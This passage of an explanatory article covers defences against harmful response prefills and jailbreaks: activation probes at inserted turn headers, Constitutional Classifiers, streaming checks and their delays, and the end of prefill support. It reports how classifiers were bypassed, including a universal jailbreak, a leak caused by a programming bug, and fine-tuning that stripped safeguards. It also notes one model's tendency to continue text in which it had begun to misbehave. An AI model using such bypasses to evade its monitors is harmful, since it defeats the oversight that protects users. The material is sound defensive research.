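| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91–95 | 1.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 96–100 | 8.6 |
| Inserted header, rethinking | 79–94 | 6.2 |
| Inserted header, probe | 99.7–100 | 0.4 |

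The probe's 0.4% includes only its own false alarms, not the harmless requests that Gemma itself refuses. On seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, the probe wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of answers. Llama Guard 4 stopped 13.2% of answers on one of these tests, a broad test of knowledge.

The test with harmful openings probably overstates how well the probe works. The researchers took both the openings and the harmful training examples from GPT models whose safety training they had undone, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise those models' writing style.

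Jailbreaks are a fairer test, because the protected model writes the harmful text itself. With a check every 25 tokens, the probe lowered the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma from 76.5% to 2.0%. Rethinking lowered it to 19.5% and recovery training to only 62.5%. But Granite Guardian did slightly better than the probe, at 0.5%, so reading the model's own activations isn't clearly more accurate than using a good separate classifier.

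Rethinking works only if the model tends to refuse at the start of a turn. Against Ministral-8B, a less cautious model, the same attacks succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 60% with rethinking and 2% with the probe. The researchers describe the signal that the probe finds as the model's innate sense of harm. That may overstate it, because any model that understands text well might represent harmful subjects differently from harmless ones. Training the same probe on a base model would show how much of the signal comes from safety training.

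### Claude Sonnet 4 after a long harmful opening

The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted prefills. On one set of requests, a harmful opening of 100 tokens brought its refusal rate below 25%. With longer openings, the rate fell to between 0% and about 15% on all four sets. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, resisted supplied openings far better, but they used different openings.

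Anthropic's service doesn't reveal activations, so the researchers could test only the rethinking version. They couldn't insert the header directly, so they added another assistant message containing only the word "assistant", which made the service start a new turn. Claude then refused at least 90% of the time on every set, even after openings of up to 2,500 tokens.

This is strong evidence that a long harmful opening doesn't remove the model's ability to refuse, but weaker evidence about the header itself, because the extra message also ended the interrupted sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely refused in the middle of a sentence but could refuse when it began a new one. The scoring also counted only stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it may have missed some refusals.

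### Why the choice of token matters

The probe succeeded even though Zhou and colleagues found that their probe's accuracy fell almost to chance after a forced agreeable opening. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues trained their probe at the end of the request, and a pattern that indicates harm there may mean something else after "Sure".

An inserted header avoids this problem because its tokens and their role are always the same, so differences between the activations at two such headers come from the text before them. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that as responses grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to distinguish at the inserted header but harder to distinguish at the last token the model had written. The word in the header that names the speaker often gave the clearest signal, and a line break worked much less well.

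A probe can also detect harm from ordinary tokens if it is designed for them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to check every token that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. The probe combined activations from all the model's layers, and they averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. The probe performed worse with fewer layers.

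Their task was narrower, detecting only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the result shows that information about harm remains present between headers. The header makes that information easier to read with a simple probe.

### Classifiers that watch a response

Anthropic has combined such probes with separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used one classifier for the user's request and another for the response. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing allowed and forbidden subjects, and had language models generate training examples from it. After each token, the response classifier estimated the chance that the complete response would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the service stopped the response. It could not reverse that decision, so the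 user lost the rest of a good answer whenever there was a false alarm.

With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests on chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

People also spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an earlier, stricter prototype. A programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all requests in a subject. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

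A classifier that reads only the response can miss harmful answers, because attackers can get the model to replace dangerous terms with harmless ones, so that the answer makes sense only alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, then reduced the computation it needed. In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the decision depends on a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

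The table compares four versions. A serious breach is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| What checks the exchange | Serious breaches | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic (%) | Computing cost, first version = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and response | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
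| A small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 28 |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is much more certain than the gain in security. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between some versions.

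Classifiers that cover more subjects probably interrupt more people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of advanced AI. When a request triggers one of Fable 5's safeguards, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average and that some of the requests are harmless. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and the 5% includes correct alarms. But a false alarm is less disruptive when another model answers the request than when the request is refused.

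### Judging a response from its beginning

A classifier that runs during generation has to score incomplete text, but most training labels apply to a whole response. Suppose two responses share a harmless first paragraph and only one later turns harmful. A classifier trained on every partial response, each labeled according to the whole response, will give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm.

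Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving some positions more weight in training. Let zₜ be the probe's average score over the 16 tokens up to position t. The weight of that position is

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / ∑ₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

where the sum covers all positions s in the exchange and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The training loss is the weighted sum of the prediction errors at all the positions. The researchers set τ to 1. If zₜ is −3 in a harmless opening and 3 in the harmful part, each harmful position counts about 400 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then give the opening a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, a high score anywhere also receives most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

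Another solution is to label the harmful tokens individually. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on complete responses do worse on partial ones, and introduces a set of 29,000 labelled exchanges to address this. But *NExT-Guard* (2026) argues that such labels are impractical in fields like law and medicine, where the line between harmful and harmless text is subtle. It also found that one classifier trained this way relied too heavily on individual words. Its method tracks internal signals that indicate risk and needs no extra training.

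A classifier can also predict what is likely to come next. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba and Wataoka (2026) train theirs by sampling possible continuations of a partial response. For instance, if seven of ten continuations are harmful, the estimated risk is 0.7. This estimates Eₜ in Young's theory, the expected harm of the finished response given the text so far.

The forecasting classifier scored 81.9 on partial responses, on a scale that combines missed harm and false alarms, compared with 80.4 for a similar classifier trained to find where harm begins. The improvement is small, but forecasting could allow a service to stop a response before the harmful details appear. However, the right forecast depends on which model is writing, because an opening that one model would continue harmfully might lead another to refuse.

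*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about checking requests. A classifier that reads only the request has to reject any request that could get a harmful response from any model. One that also reads the start of the response can take account of how this particular model is responding, which should prevent some unnecessary refusals.

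### How much text to hold back

If a service streams a response and checks it every 100 tokens, a harmful passage that starts at a random point will run for about 50 tokens on average before the next check. If the service holds back the latest 100 tokens, it can hide those harmful tokens from the user, as long as the check recognises the harm. At 50 tokens a second, holding back 100 tokens delays the text by two seconds.

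Checking every 25 tokens instead of every 100 would reduce the delay to half a second but require four times as many checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the system would stop about 4% of harmless 1,000-token responses, up from about 1%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because checks on the same response tend to agree.

The time a check takes also matters. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that their probe took about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the response's length. A separate classifier took nearly 500 milliseconds to read a response of 10,000 tokens. However, a separate classifier can save its earlier calculations instead of rereading everything, as Sharma and colleagues' classifier does. Rethinking is slower than the probe because it can add up to 20 tokens of writing at every check.

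A short delay won't help if the harm becomes clear only much later, as it may when an attacker has the model write in code. Waiting for the full response gives the classifier the most evidence, but the user sees nothing until the end. Delay matters less when a model acts as an agent, because nobody is waiting to read the next word. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest running the check just before the agent carries out an action.

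### Services that no longer accept prefills

Anthropic no longer accepts prefills for Claude models from version 4.6 onward, and requests that include one return an error. Earlier models still accept them. The change also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an update from the software company Agno.

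Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. It doesn't mention safety. There may also be a technical reason. Prefilling was already unavailable when a model used extended thinking, according to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, and several of the newest Claude models always have thinking switched on.

The limit on prefilling removes the most direct way to force how a reply begins. Customers can still place harmful text in the model's context by putting finished assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation, but the model then starts its reply after a new header. In the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, starting a new turn after the harmful text restored most refusals.

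Newer models are not necessarily better at resisting prefills. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 somewhat more vulnerable to them than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 was also more likely to continue text in which it had supposedly begun to misbehave on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw this too. Anthropic does not consider the behaviour entirely new or actively dangerous. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is slightly more vulnerable to prefills than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

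Customers can't prefill either of these models, so the results mainly concern what might happen if a response began badly in some other way. They also show that withdrawing a feature can hide a weakness from outside testers without removing it from the model.

In late 2025, DeepSeek let customers supply part of an answer, while OpenAI documented no such feature for GPT-5.2.

### What users lose

Most of the old uses of prefilling have substitutes. Anthropic recommends using its structured outputs feature to get answers in a fixed format, and telling the model directly to skip introductory remarks. Developers can move reminders from the assistant's turn to the user's message. According to the guide, a clear request should now be enough to avoid unnecessary refusals.

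Without prefilling, resuming an interrupted response is less convenient. The developer has to quote the end of the interrupted text in a new user message and ask the model to continue from there, or retry the whole request. Because the model is starting a new turn, it may repeat itself or change its wording, so the two parts may not join as neatly as they did with a prefill.

The change also affected existing software. Agno reports that conversations ending with an assistant message had caused malformed requests or failures without warning, and its software now adds a user message at the end. Supplying a cautious opening to the response can make some models safer, and developers lose that option too.

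### Models that anyone can download

These checks and limits work only while the company controls the computers that run the model. People who download a model's weights can prefill its responses, remove a classifier, ignore a probe's warning or delete the code that inserts a new header. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee safety in this situation.

A company that hosts an open model can still protect its own service with checks, but users who object to them can run the same weights elsewhere. A defence for open models therefore has to be in the weights. Recovery training provides such a defence, but its effect can be fragile. Fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions reduced a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate after a 100-token harmful opening from 90% to about 10%.

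Checks outside the model are more useful when customers train a hosted model but never receive its weights, because the company can keep monitoring the output even after a customer changes the model's behaviour. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used such a service from OpenAI to train a GPT model that answered every harmful request in their tests.

In the same kind of test, after 1,000 steps of harmless training, the probe still stopped more than 99% of Gemma's responses that began with 100 harmful tokens. It did less well against jailbreaks, and after 500 steps one automatic attack got past it 50% of the time, up from 2% before the training. A company that lets customers train its models would therefore need to retest the probe on each new version, and probably retrain it for some of them.
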